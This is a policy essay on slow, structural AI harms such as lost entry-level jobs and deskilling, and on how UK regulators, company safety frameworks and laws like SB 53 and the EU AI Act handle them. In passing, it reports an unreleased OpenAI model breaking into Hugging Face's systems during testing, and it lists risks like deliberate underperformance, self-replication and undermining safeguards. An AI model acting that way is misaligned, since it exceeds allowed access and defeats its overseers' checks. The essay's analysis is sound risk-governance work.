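Some of the gaps that Bengio and colleagues identify are basic. Few countries have good data on which occupations actually use AI, so most studies rely on estimates of how exposed each occupation is to it. Researchers know little about the new jobs AI creates, and studies of retraining, the usual proposed remedy, have mixed results. There is no agreed definition of autonomy for people who work with AI. Few outsiders can study real conversations with AI, and few studies follow users for long. Bengio and colleagues considered evidence published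 before December 2025. Newer payroll data make the change in young people's employment harder to dismiss, but they don't show which employers use AI or how much.

### Harm without an incident

Incident reporting works well for harms that can be traced to a specific event, such as the 2018 Uber crash. An incident database collects reports of events in which an AI system caused harm or nearly did, and an entry usually identifies the event, the system and the people affected.

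The shortfall in young people's employment doesn't produce an event that anyone could report. If occupations exposed to AI employ 81 young people when they would otherwise have employed 100, nobody can name the missing 19. Each of them was turned down for a job or never saw it advertised, which happens to people all the time, and employers dismissed nobody.

The clinicians' loss of skill is even harder to record, because the harm occurs when the AI is switched off. Suppose they used to find 100 tumours and now find 94. Each of the six they miss looks like an ordinary human error. No AI system failed, so nobody can correctly name one on a reporting form, and a reviewer who reads the six cases one at a time will not find the cause. The loss of skill is visible only in the detection rate, and only if someone measured that rate before the AI was introduced.

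Incident counts also lack a denominator, such as the number of users. If reports double while the number of users triples, the rate per user falls by a third, even though the database appears to show a growing problem. Dramatic cases are also easier to find because they are more likely to be in the news. Bengio and colleagues mention isolated press reports of psychosis and suicide among chatbot users, but say there is no clear evidence that chatbots cause any particular mental health condition. Such reports can't replace measurement, but researchers can use several similar cases to decide what to measure.

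Continuous monitoring is possible where suitable records exist. For example, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab and ADP publish a dashboard that tracks employment by workers' experience and exposure to AI. But none of the studies discussed above describes a law or rule that requires anyone to act if what it measures gets worse. Other laws may still apply to the products involved, regardless of the measurements.

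| Signal | Evidence that AI caused it | Binding response tied to the signal |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer young workers in exposed occupations | Moderate: the pattern fits AI, but earlier downturns look similar | None described; a public dashboard tracks it |
| Falling computing enrolment in the US | Weak to moderate: fear of AI is plausible, but other causes overlap | None described; colleges can use the figures for planning |
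| More loneliness among young people who use AI as a friend | Weak: lonely people may seek out AI | None described; OpenAI has published estimates of users' attachment |
| Clinicians worse at detecting tumours without AI | Moderate for this one case | None described; some researchers suggest testing staff periodically |
| Less variety in some ChatGPT users' messages | Weak: the direction differs between models | None described; Qiu and colleagues recommend randomised experiments |
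| More AI-written text online | Strong for the volume, weak for any loss of reliability | None described; detection tools are in development |

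## Why detecting a structural risk does not reduce it

Payroll records show young people losing ground in occupations exposed to AI, but no employer has to hire anyone because of them. More accurate records would not change that. The argument for going beyond detection has three premises:

1. No single actor gains enough by reducing the risk alone.
2. Learning more about the risk doesn't change what that actor would gain.
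3. The harm may become hard to reverse before anyone can prove its cause.

If so, somebody must have both the duty and the means to act on incomplete proof. This conclusion also depends on the unstated premise that whoever has these powers would use them and do more good than harm.

### When information changes behaviour

The first two premises hold for the two firms that each gain by cutting safety tests, whatever the other does. Telling both firms exactly how much they harm the public does not change their payoffs. The second premise is weaker when a firm has underestimated its own losses.

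Suppose many banks rely on the same cloud provider, and adding a second provider would cost one bank £10 million a year. It would save that bank £4 million a year in expected losses from outages, and save other banks and the public £20 million, because one bank's failure to make payments disrupts the rest. The change is worth £14 million overall, but the bank would lose £6 million by making it. If a new study shows that outages are twice as likely as the bank had thought, its own saving rises to £8 million, which is still less than the cost. The bank would add the second provider out of self-interest only if outages were more than two and a half times as likely as it had thought.

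Publicity about a risk can change behaviour through customers, investors and voters, but it may not reach every source of the risk. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy the ozone that shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. Many Americans switched to roll-on deodorants and pump sprays, and some manufacturers dropped CFCs, before the US government banned most CFC aerosols in 1978. Shoppers could see which products were sprays, and the alternatives were cheap. But shoppers had much less influence over the CFCs used in refrigeration, foam and electronics cleaning. Those uses kept growing, and by the mid-1980s world production was rising again.

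Most structural risks from AI are more like the refrigerators than the spray cans. For instance, someone buying accounting software can't tell whether its maker still trains junior programmers. Publicity can also make competition worse. Players in Fernández Domingos and Han's racing experiment tended to copy an opponent's unsafe choice, so a report that firms are cutting corners on safety might encourage others to do the same.

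### What a delay costs

Whether the third premise holds depends on how fast the harm grows and how long a response takes. Suppose a harm doubles every nine months, so that T months after the first signal it is 2^(T/9) times as large. Suppose also that a government starting from nothing takes 36 months to put a law into effect.

| Months after the signal | Progress towards the law | Size of the harm |
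|---|---|---|
| 0 | First signal | 1 |
| 9 | Researchers confirm the signal | 2 |
| 21 | Consultation and drafting end | 5 |
| 30 | Parliament passes the law | 10 |
| 36 | The law takes effect | 16 |

The harm therefore grows 16-fold before the law applies. If an existing rule required action at nine months, it would only double.

This calculation assumes that the doubling time stays constant. Real harms often grow more slowly as they approach a limit. If this one followed an S-shaped curve towards a ceiling of ten times its starting size, it would reach 1.8 times that size at nine months and 6.4 times at 36 months. Delay would still increase the harm, but by much less.

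Real harms may also grow more slowly. The employment gap that Brynjolfsson and colleagues measured among young workers rose from 15% in July 2025 to 19% in June 2026. If it kept growing at the same percentage rate, it would double about every 32 months and reach roughly 41% after another 36 months. If it instead rose by four points every 11 months, it would reach about 32% by then. Two measurements aren't enough to tell which pattern is right, or whether the gap will keep growing.

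A harm that grows quickly may still be easy to reverse. College applicants could return to computing within a year or two if job prospects improved, but replacing a missing generation of experienced engineers would take much longer because each needs years of practice. The third premise is true of some structural risks and not others, so it needs to be checked for each risk.

Waiting also has value when the evidence is improving. Suppose a rule costs 30 whenever it starts, the harm stands at 10 when the signal appears, and the rule stops the harm growing but doesn't undo it. Acting after nine months costs 30 whether or not the risk is real, plus 20 in harm if it is. Waiting 36 months reveals the truth, so nobody pays for an unnecessary rule, but if the risk is real the harm has reached 160. If p is the probability that the risk is real, acting early is cheaper when

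30 + 20p < 190p,

which means that p must be above about 18%. If the harm doubles every six years instead, p must be above about 90%. Early action on weak evidence therefore makes sense for fast harms but is hard to justify for slow ones, unless they are also irreversible.

Early rules may also target the wrong problem. Earlier downturns hurt young workers too, so a law against automating junior jobs would do little for them if the cause this time were weak demand. HFW's *AI in financial services* (2026), a law firm's briefing, cites an industry group's warning that prescriptive rules for AI may be out of date by the time they are written. This is a good argument against detailed early rules, but a weaker one against early steps that a regulator can easily undo, such as making firms report which tasks they have automated, which would also improve the evidence.

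### The dispute over "wait and see" in UK finance

British finance is a useful test of the argument because its authorities already have duties and powers. The Bank of England is responsible for financial stability, and its Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) supervises banks and insurers. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) protects consumers and polices markets. The Treasury, the finance ministry, decides which suppliers are so important to finance that regulators should oversee them directly.

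In February 2025 the Treasury Committee, a group of MPs that scrutinises all three bodies, opened an inquiry into AI. Its report, *Artificial intelligence in financial services* (2026), published on 20 January 2026, accused the authorities of a "wait and see" approach that exposed the public and the financial system to potentially serious harm. More than three-quarters of UK financial firms were already using AI, according to Claims Journal. The committee's chair, Meg Hillier, said she did "not feel confident that our financial system is prepared" for a major AI incident.

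Some of the MPs' worries concerned individual customers, such as opaque credit decisions and misleading advice from chatbots. Others were closer to structural risk. Many firms depended on a few American technology companies, and in October 2025, during the inquiry, an outage at Amazon's cloud business, AWS, knocked Lloyds Banking Group and other companies offline. The MPs also worried that AI traders that react alike could all sell at once, which economists call herding.

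The MPs made three recommendations:

- The FCA should publish guidance by the end of 2026 on how its rules apply to AI and when senior managers are accountable for harm it causes.
- The Bank and the FCA should run stress tests specific to AI, to prepare firms for market shocks that AI causes.
- The Treasury should designate the major AI and cloud providers as critical third parties by the end of 2026, which would put their services to finance under direct oversight.

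The committee did not ask for a new set of AI laws. As HFW pointed out, it also had no power to impose its recommendations, so it depended on publicity and on the three authorities.

The Bank rejected the charge on 1 April in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* (Breeden, 2026), written by Sarah Breeden, its deputy governor for financial stability. The Bank had issued principles in 2023 for how banks should manage the risks of their models, including AI models, and had made AI a supervisory priority for 2026. Its Financial Policy Committee handles macroprudential policy, which is regulation aimed at the stability of the whole financial system rather than of each firm alone. It had been monitoring four areas since April 2025: banks' and insurers' core decisions, financial markets, AI suppliers and cyberattacks.

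Breeden also supported monitoring first because the evidence suggested that firms had not yet adopted advanced AI in ways that would threaten the financial system, although the risks would probably increase, "potentially rapidly". Monitoring would help the Bank to calibrate any intervention. Breeden agreed that stress tests were valuable, and said that the Bank was analysing possible scenarios and working to add AI to its cyber and operational tests. It was also developing simulations with foreign counterparts to find out when AI traders would herd.

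The Treasury and the FCA rejected the label too. The Treasury Committee's *AI in financial services* (2026) contains all three replies, which were published on 16 April. According to Regulation Tomorrow (2026), the Treasury argued that existing rules already required firms to manage AI risks, and expected to make its first designations that year. Wiles (2026), in *Regulators reject AI “wait and see” criticism*, adds that the Treasury said it supported safe adoption, not adoption at any cost. The FCA replied that its rules on conduct, governance and consumer protection already covered AI, and pointed to its work with firms, including schemes that let them test AI under its supervision, and to a review of how AI would affect retail finance into the 2030s.

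Both sides had a point. In January the Treasury had designated nobody, although the powers came from a 2023 Act and the regulators had published detailed rules in November 2024. Much of the work Breeden listed, such as surveys, roundtables and a consortium with industry, was detection in the sense used here. Breeden promised that the Bank "will not hesitate to act when justified" but named no measurement that would justify action. But the Bank had done more than run surveys, and holding back was reasonable if it was right about how firms were using AI.

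The existing rules that cover AI work well for harm that one firm does to its own customers, but not for herding. HFW gives the example of customers whom AI unfairly excludes from financial products, and notes that firms owe them the same duties whether a person or a machine decides. Herding could still happen if every firm followed the rules and managed its own risks, because their similar systems could all sell at the same moment.

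The authorities have since acted on all three recommendations, at least in part. The Treasury started with cloud providers, and regulators began overseeing Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle on 13 July (FCA, *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury*, 2026). Wraight reports that a second round in November brought the total to nine companies (*Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*, 2026). The oversight covers only specific services, and none of the nine is a specialist AI developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic, although the big cloud companies also sell access to AI models.

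The FCA met the deadline for guidance with *AI in financial services* (2026), dated 19 October, which gives examples of good and poor practice. The guidance is meant to help firms apply the existing framework, according to LawFuel's *Law & AI* (2026). The FCA also warned firms about "overreliance" on AI providers, O'Hanlon (2026) reports in *FCA guidance warns about 'overreliance' on AI providers*. A warning may help a bank that has overlooked its own exposure, but it doesn't change the finances of a bank that would lose £6 million by adding a second supplier. In November the FCA added expectations for AI agents. Albu (2026), in *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services*, explains that the FCA is most concerned about agents that move money, arrange loans or invest at speed and scale.

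Stress testing has gone more slowly. In October the Bank was still considering a test of AI's effect on the financial sector, according to Claims Journal's *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector* (2026). Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026) reports that the Bank will include threats from advanced AI in its 2027 test of operational resilience. That test covers cyber incidents and the disruption they cause, but the MPs had asked for one about market shocks. Yet in the same month the Bank's Financial Policy Committee warned that AI agents responding to similar information could amplify market swings, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026).

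It is hard to say how much the MPs' criticism contributed. Before they reported, the Treasury was already gathering evidence for designations, and the Bank had said in December 2025 that preparations were advancing. Morrison Foerster's *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties* (2026) mentions both the October outage and the MPs' inquiry as background to the July announcement. The first designations came about nine months after the outage and about three years after the 2023 Act that allowed them. The Treasury could act that quickly after the outage because the law was already in place.

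Monitoring can also be too infrequent to support a quick response. The Bank and the FCA survey firms' use of AI every two years, and ran the fourth survey in 2026. A harm that doubled every nine months would grow more than sixfold between surveys. Supervisors talk to firms in the meantime, but those conversations don't produce comparable figures.

### Policy myopia

Officials may have evidence of a structural risk and the power to act on it, and still delay. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (Sahoo, 2026) attributes this to policy myopia, the tendency to put visible crises ahead of structural risks that are hard to see. For example, a minister gets credit for responding to a bank outage but not for preventing one, because nobody notices that it was prevented.

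Sahoo expects advanced AI to make this worse in three ways. AI systems that choose what officials see will favour whatever attracts the most attention. Each crisis will then take money and staff from prevention, until the people who could forecast slow risks have left and the institution can no longer plan for them. Finally, AI systems that allocate resources will keep the values that prevailed when they were built, and by then people will no longer be able to challenge them.

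The argument comes with a simple model. Let C be an institution's capacity to question and change what its AI systems recommend, and let D be the share of decisions it delegates to them. In a year when people don't use that capacity,

next year's C = this year's C × (1 − 0.08D − 0.09).

An institution that delegates half of its decisions keeps 87% of its capacity each year, so it loses half of it in about five years. As capacity falls, the institution delegates more, which reduces capacity further. Sahoo reports that capacity falls past the point of no return within 15 to 20 years, or 25 to 35 years with standard remedies such as formal ways to contest AI decisions.

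These dates deserve little weight. The equation has no term for recruiting or training people, so capacity can stay level or fall but never rise. It therefore assumes the irreversibility that Sahoo wants to demonstrate. The evidence for the two rates is also weak. One source for the 9% is a psychology article, *No temporal decay in verbal short-term memory*, which has very little bearing on how quickly a ministry loses its experts.

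But the basic idea of policy myopia doesn't depend on the model, and it fits part of the British case. The cloud outage was a visible crisis, and the Treasury designated cloud providers within a year. Herding by AI traders has not yet caused a comparable crisis, and the Bank has not announced a market-wide test for it. A more ordinary explanation is that regulators could see exactly which cloud services had failed, but still need simulations to learn when AI traders would herd. Outsiders may not be able to tell myopia from reasonable caution, which is one reason to ask officials to state in advance what evidence would make them act.

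Sahoo also warns of "legitimacy laundering", in which a formal procedure can reassure people without changing any decisions. For example, people who know they can object to an AI system's decisions may not notice that the objections almost never succeed. A dashboard could have a similar effect if the public assumes that somebody has to respond to it.

### Why countries acted quickly on the ozone layer

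The usual example of detection leading to action is the ozone layer. In May 1985, scientists from the British Antarctic Survey reported that ozone over Antarctica was falling steeply each spring. In September 1987, only 28 months later, two dozen countries signed the Montreal Protocol, which required them to halve their use of CFCs by 1998.

The response looks slower when measured from Molina and Rowland's warning, 13 years before the treaty. During those years some governments banned CFC sprays, but most did little about other uses. Countries did adopt a framework agreement on protecting the ozone layer, two months before the Antarctic findings appeared, so they had a forum ready when the evidence became alarming, much as the Treasury had its 2023 Act. They also agreed to the cuts before scientists had firmly established that CFCs caused the Antarctic hole. Waiting for proof would have prolonged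 the damage, because CFCs stay in the atmosphere for decades. Even with the treaty, scientists don't expect Antarctic ozone to return to its 1980 level until about 2066.

The first premise was false for the United States, the most important country. Official US estimates at the time put the benefit to Americans of cutting CFCs at well over $1 trillion, mainly from avoided skin cancers, even if no other country joined in. The cost was about $21 billion. Few governments or companies have so strong a reason to act alone on structural risks from AI.

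CFCs were also easier to regulate than structural risks from AI. They were a small family of chemicals, a few large companies made most of them, and officials could measure production in tonnes. DuPont, the largest producer, resisted controls for years but eventually supported a treaty, partly because it could hope to sell the substitutes. Lost skills and uniform ideas have no equivalent unit of measurement, and companies often have no substitute product to sell.

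The treaty then changed the incentives of countries that might have stayed out. Members restricted trade in CFCs with non-members, so a country that refused to join would lose markets. From 1990 a fund paid poorer countries' extra costs of complying. The trade restrictions and the fund dealt with the collective action problem directly, which further measurements of the ozone layer could not have done.

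The Montreal Protocol's regular reviews also provide a partial answer to the worry about early rules. Its members must review the science at least every four years, and they soon tightened the original target. In 1990 they agreed to end most CFC use by 2000, and two years later richer countries brought their date forward to 1996. But the early rule created a new problem, because some of the replacements for CFCs turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases. Countries didn't agree to reduce those until 2016.

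Dependence on cloud companies is probably the AI risk most like CFCs. There are only a few large suppliers, regulators can list their customers, and an outage has an obvious source. British authorities have also gone furthest on this risk. The decline in entry-level hiring has none of these advantages, since thousands of employers contribute to it and none of them has to do anything unusual.

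## How current safety frameworks and laws treat slow, shared harms

The decline in entry-level hiring could cause slow harm shared among many firms, which makes it a good test of existing safety rules. Suppose firms in many professions give AI the work they used to give trainees. Each firm saves money, and the results are good as long as experienced people check them. When those people retire, too few former trainees are ready to replace them, and more mistakes get through. No model has malfunctioned, nobody has misused one, and no single firm could prevent the shortage by taking on more trainees.

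Invented numbers make this test harm easier to compare with the thresholds in frameworks and laws. A profession has 100,000 people who can check AI's work. Each year 4,000 retire and 4,000 trainees finish five years of training. If every firm halves its intake of trainees, the number of checkers stays the same for five years, then falls by 2,000 a year. Fifteen years after the cut, 80,000 are left. If there are 1,000 firms of equal size, each accounts for only 20 of the missing 20,000 people. Suppose that, by then, 200,000 mistakes a year go uncaught because of the shortage, and each costs $100,000. Together they cost $20 billion a year, although no single mistake is a disaster.

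Nobody has shown that this will happen. The payroll records of young workers are at most early evidence of the first step.

### OpenAI's five criteria

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has an explicit entry test. OpenAI makes a capability a "tracked category", which it measures for each covered release and prepares safeguards against, only if the resulting risk meets five criteria:

1. **Plausible:** there is a causal path from frontier AI to severe harm. The test harm has one.
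2. **Measurable:** OpenAI can build or adopt tests of the model's capabilities that closely track the potential for harm. The test harm fails here.
3. **Severe:** the harm would kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or do hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage. At $20 billion a year, the test harm does $200 billion of damage in ten years. The definition sets no period over which to count.
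4. **Net new:** the outcome could not have come about in the same way, at the same scale or cost, with the tools of 2021. The test harm probably passes. Outsourcing and earlier machines eroded skills too, but not in so many professions at once.
5. **Instantaneous or irremediable:** people feel the severe harm immediately, or it is inevitable because there is no feasible remedy. The test harm might pass on the second half.

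The second criterion is a problem because a model's test score can't track a harm when much of the cause lies in how firms hire. Suppose firms in two countries use the same model, but only one country subsidises trainees. The model gets the same score on any test of accounting skill in both countries, but only the country without subsidies runs short of accountants.

The fifth criterion is broader than it looks. Once the mistakes begin to mount, several years of harm are unavoidable, because a new checker takes five years to train and some of the people who could have taught them have retired. Whether this makes the harm irremediable depends on what "feasible" means, since a government could pay for training but perhaps no firm could afford it alone. The criterion also concerns the outcome "once realized", so OpenAI could apply it to a forecast without waiting for the damage.

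Failing one criterion is enough to keep the test harm out of OpenAI's tracked categories, which are biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. It could still lead to a "research category", a capability that might contribute to severe harm but doesn't yet meet the criteria. OpenAI promises to study how these capabilities could cause harm, improve its measurements and publish summaries where feasible. The five current research categories are long-range autonomy, deliberate underperformance in tests, self-replication, undermining safeguards, and nuclear and radiological threats, none of which concerns work.

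OpenAI deals with some other risks outside its Preparedness Framework. According to *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, it handles persuasion through rules for its models' behaviour, limits on political campaigning and investigations of misuse. Its public policy agenda lists "Workforce and economic transition" as a priority (OpenAI, 2026). That may influence governments, but it gives nobody at OpenAI a reason to hold back a model.

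A risk that fits the framework can get a much stronger response. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* explains that in August 2026 the company had preliminary evidence that Astra, a model it was developing, might meet the framework's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. Another unreleased model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during testing. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused work on Astra and made new monitoring compulsory for its most capable training runs, which required about 20% more computing. OpenAI had not been running this monitoring on the model that broke into Hugging Face, because it had underestimated the model. Still, the threshold was a stated signal and the pause was a costly response to it, which comes close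 to accounting for a risk in the sense used here.

At the same time, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the framework (Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026)). Both events that prompted the rewrite concerned what a single model could do or had done, so they give little reason to expect the new version to cover slow economic harms.

### Collective action and "structural risks" in other company frameworks

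Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) uses a broader idea of catastrophe. A footnote gives existential threats and "fundamental destabilization of global systems" as examples. The second could plausibly cover a society that can no longer check the work it depends on. In early December, Anthropic (2026) still listed version 3.4, which took effect in July, as the newest.

The policy's table of thresholds is narrower. Its "Capability or usage threshold" column has four entries. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, one concerns misaligned AI in high-stakes settings and one concerns automated research. The entry on misaligned AI is partly about usage, because it covers systems that people rely on heavily. But those systems must also be capable of some subterfuge, and the entry is concerned with sabotage, whereas the AI in the test harm makes honest mistakes. A shortage of checkers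 would make sabotage harder to spot, so Anthropic could mention it in a risk report under this entry, but the shortage would not cross a threshold by itself. Anthropic leaves other concerns to its usage policy and its research on societal impacts.

Anthropic is unusually direct about competitive incentives between developers. Earlier versions of its policy committed it to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The February 2026 version separated what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic attributes the change to a "collective action problem", in which the least careful developers would set the pace if one developer paused while others continued with weak safeguards.

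Some of Anthropic's promises now depend on its competitors. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with highly capable models can show it has contained catastrophic risk, Anthropic will match their standard, delaying its own models if necessary. If it has a clear lead, it will delay until it can make its own strong case for safety. Such promises make sense in the safety-testing game between firms A and B, where neither wants to be the only one that tests. But the test harm involves thousands of employers as well as a few developers, and an agreement among developers to secure their models would not change any employer's reasons for cutting trainees.

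Another rule in the policy would suit shared harms quite well. A developer can always argue that its rivals' models would cause much of the same harm even if it held back its own. If that argument plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the risk report. Where the risk across the industry is high, the report must also compare rivals' safeguards and describe what Anthropic has done to encourage regulation. But these duties apply only to the catastrophic risks the policy covers.

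Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) uses the term "structural risks". It warns that models able to automate AI research may "reduce society's overall ability to manage AI risks", which could lead to severe harm through misalignment, misuse or structural risks. A shortage of people who can check AI would also reduce that ability, but Google applies the warning only to AI research. The framework's other critical capability levels concern weapons, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation.

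According to *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI* (Rijo, 2026), Google published version 3.1 of its safety framework in April 2026, and it was still the newest version in late September. This version added lower "tracked" levels for harm that is significant but not severe. These levels extend the framework to smaller harms in the areas it already covers, but not to slower ones.

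Under the framework, a model that reaches none of the levels "will be deemed to pose an acceptable level of risk" for development and release. Google reasons that such a model should lack the capabilities needed for the severe or significant scenarios. Those scenarios don't include the test harm, so a model could contribute to it and still pass. Google does promise to keep looking for other areas of severe risk, and it has separate practices for risks outside the framework.

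All three companies do measure one kind of job replacement, that of their own researchers. OpenAI has a threshold for a model that helps each of its researchers as much as a mid-career research engineer working as their assistant would. Anthropic's threshold is met if models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if the pace of AI progress doubles and automation plausibly explains it. Google's highest level for AI research is a model that can fully automate the work of any of its teams that improve AI capabilities, at roughly the same cost (Rijo). Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) reports that AI is automating some parts of AI research while people remain involved.

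The companies track this because AI research could advance faster than their safety measures. The response is stronger security and oversight, not more training for junior engineers. Even so, these thresholds show that a framework can cover what AI does in a workplace as well as what a model does in a test. The companies can measure this much more easily in their own offices than in their customers'.

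### The "single incident" in American law

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act built on company frameworks, according to GovAI. This may help explain why the laws leave out some of the same harms that the frameworks do.

SB 53, which California enacted in September 2025, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and to follow it. The text is in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), part of an archive of AI laws. A developer is large if it and its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, and the law covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that such a model will materially contribute to either of two results:

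- the death or serious injury of more than 50 people
- more than $1 billion in damage to property or loss of it.

The damage must arise from "a single incident" in which the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escapes the control of its developer or user, or acts without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft.

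The test harm costs 20 times the financial threshold every year, but each incident costs only one ten-thousandth of it. Some of the cost may not count, because a job that a young person never got is hardly a loss of property. Deleting the words "single incident" would still not cover the harm, because the model must also help with a weapon, commit a crime or escape control, and a model that does a trainee's work on request does none of these.

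The omission matches the law's stated purpose. The legislature expressed concern about catastrophic risks from "both malicious uses and malfunctions", the two categories that Zwetsloot and Dafoe criticised as incomplete in 2019. Reporting under the law will also miss the test harm, because it would produce no critical safety incident. According to AGORA's text, developers must report such incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, and California's Office of Emergency Services must publish a summary every year from 2027.

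A yearly review is unlikely to fill the gap. California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. The review does not include the definition of catastrophic risk, so it concerns which companies the law covers, not which harms. The legislature can change that definition at any time.

New York's RAISE Act helps show how much the words "single incident" matter. The bill that the legislature passed in June 2025 did not include them, but it still excluded the test harm. It defined critical harm as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in damages. The harm also had to result from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from an AI model acting without meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a crime if a person did it. Governor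 Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after legislators agreed to bring it closer to California's law, which excludes the test harm in two ways.

### The wider European definitions

The EU AI Act comes closer to covering the test harm. Its narrow legal definition of "systemic risk", in Article 3(65), doesn't require a single incident. It requires an impact on the EU market, which may come from the models' reach or from actual or foreseeable effects on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or "society as a whole". The test harm seems to qualify, since it affects many professions and spreads along the value chain through products built on general-purpose models.

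The difficult condition is that the risk must be "specific to" the high-impact capabilities of the most advanced models. Suppose older or smaller models can already do 70% of a trainee's work. A developer could argue that most of the risk exists without its newest model. A regulator could reply that firms kept hiring trainees for the other 30%, and stopped only when a more advanced model could do that too. The outcome might depend on data that neither side has.

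Developers can sign the Act's Code of Practice to help show that they comply. Appendix 1.1 of the Code gives risks to economic security and risks from concentration of power as examples. A signatory must use the types of risk in that appendix to list the risks its model might pose, and must then still decide which are systemic in the Act's sense. Appendix 1.2 adds features to consider, such as whether the risk develops quickly, sets off other risks or is hard to reverse. The test harm is slow, but it has the other two features.

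Appendix 1.4 specifies four risks that every signatory must assess: weapons, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. The test harm is not among them, so a developer assesses it further only if it decides that the harm is systemic. The Code doesn't require capability thresholds for these additional risks, and developers may use other criteria that suit the risk better. The Code therefore allows developers to include slow harms but doesn't require them to.

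OpenAI's response shows how a developer may use this choice. In May, OpenAI (2026) introduced a second framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how it complies with the Code, SB 53 and other laws. Its definition of systemic risk is fairly wide. It "includes" severe harms in general, and gives more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident only as an example. OpenAI also draws on outside research, market analyses and monitoring after release, all of which could help track the loss of skilled checkers. But the framework "currently" covers only the four categories that the Code makes compulsory. The October report on Google's Gemini 4 Argon also has sections on those four.

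A broad definition at the start of a document therefore doesn't guarantee broad coverage. METR's *Safety Security Framework* (2025), a sample framework based on the Code, defines systemic risks as those that could foreseeably cause large-scale harm to, among other things, "society at large". A developer that adopted it would still have to decide whether to study the loss of skills.

The EU's Digital Services Act, which predates the AI Act, has a structure better suited to slow harms. It requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess systemic risks at least once a year. These risks may come from the design of the service or from how people use it, and include actual or foreseeable negative effects on fundamental rights, elections, public health and people's wellbeing. Companies must take reasonable measures against the risks they find,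 pay for independent audits and give approved researchers access to data. Those that don't comply can be fined up to 6% of their worldwide turnover. These duties don't depend on how capable a model is or whether there has been an incident.

Hacker and colleagues conclude that the Digital Services Act identifies systemic risk better than the newer AI Act does, though they find both laws' descriptions of it narrow or ambiguous. They worry that discrimination at scale and widespread fabricated answers may fall outside the AI Act because it focuses on the most advanced models. They recommend wider assessments that explicitly include collective harms, and better coordination between the two laws.

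The test harm still falls outside the Digital Services Act in most cases, because accounting software in an office is neither an online platform nor a search engine. A large chatbot might qualify as a search engine, but its provider would have to assess only the risks of its own service. Each provider could correctly report that it had contributed a small part of the shortage. The same criticism applies to the AI Act.

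### The case for narrow scope

Companies and legislators have good reasons to keep these frameworks and laws narrow. A test for help with biological weapons gives a result before a model is released, while the harm used here as a test case appears years later in the records of other firms. Even then, its measured size may depend on the method. For example, adjusting the payroll data for education cut young workers' shortfall from 18 points to 9. A rule that required action at 15 points would apply without the adjustment but not with it.

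Legal certainty is another reason. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology, when it reviews who is covered, to consider whether developers can tell in advance if they are covered, whether the decision is simple and whether outsiders can verify it (AGORA). A count of training operations meets all three criteria reasonably well. A ban on "contributing to a shortage of skilled staff" would meet them poorly, because a developer couldn't know before release how thousands of employers would behave over the next 15 years. The developer might be punished for those employers' decisions, or be unable to tell what it had to do to comply.

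The strongest argument is that a developer has limited control, because customers can go elsewhere, as they can with the apps that make abusive images. If a developer with 30% of the market made its models refuse trainees' work, and four-fifths of that use moved to rivals, total use of AI for this work would fall by only 6%. Google similarly says that some of its own safeguards are considerably less valuable to society unless other companies adopt them too.

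Safety frameworks also risk spreading attention too thinly. OpenAI set a high bar for severe harm so that the worst risks would get attention in proportion to their size. Google DeepMind (2025) likewise sharpened its definitions to identify the threats that need the strictest controls. A pathogen could kill thousands of people within weeks, so the people who decide on a release can reasonably worry about that first.

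These arguments show why a developer probably shouldn't block a release because of the test harm, but they are much less convincing as reasons to ignore it. A developer can't control whom its customers hire, but it could estimate how often they use its models for work that trainees normally do. A duty to publish that estimate could be precise even if the eventual harm can't be precisely defined. OpenAI already accepts that monitoring after release may work better than tests before release for many risks of harmful manipulation. Monitoring may also work better for lost skills.

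The argument from control also becomes weaker when legislators use company frameworks as a starting point. A developer may sensibly leave out harms it can't prevent alone, but a legislature can change the rules for every developer and employer at once. Rules for professional training may be a better place to deal with entry-level jobs than a frontier-model law like SB 53, but leaving the harm to other laws is only a good answer if one of them covers it.

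### Where the test harm drops out

| Text | What might admit the harm | Where it drops out |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Preparedness Framework | "Irremediable" harm; research categories | "Measurable": tests of a model can't track firms' hiring |
| OpenAI: Frontier Governance Framework | A definition that includes severe harm in general | The list of four categories |
| Anthropic: Responsible Scaling Policy | "Fundamental destabilization of global systems" | The four thresholds, none of which concerns lost skills |
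| Google: Frontier Safety Framework | "Structural risks" as a route to severe harm | The route starts only from AI research |
| California's SB 53 | Losses above $1 billion | "Single incident", and the listed kinds of conduct |
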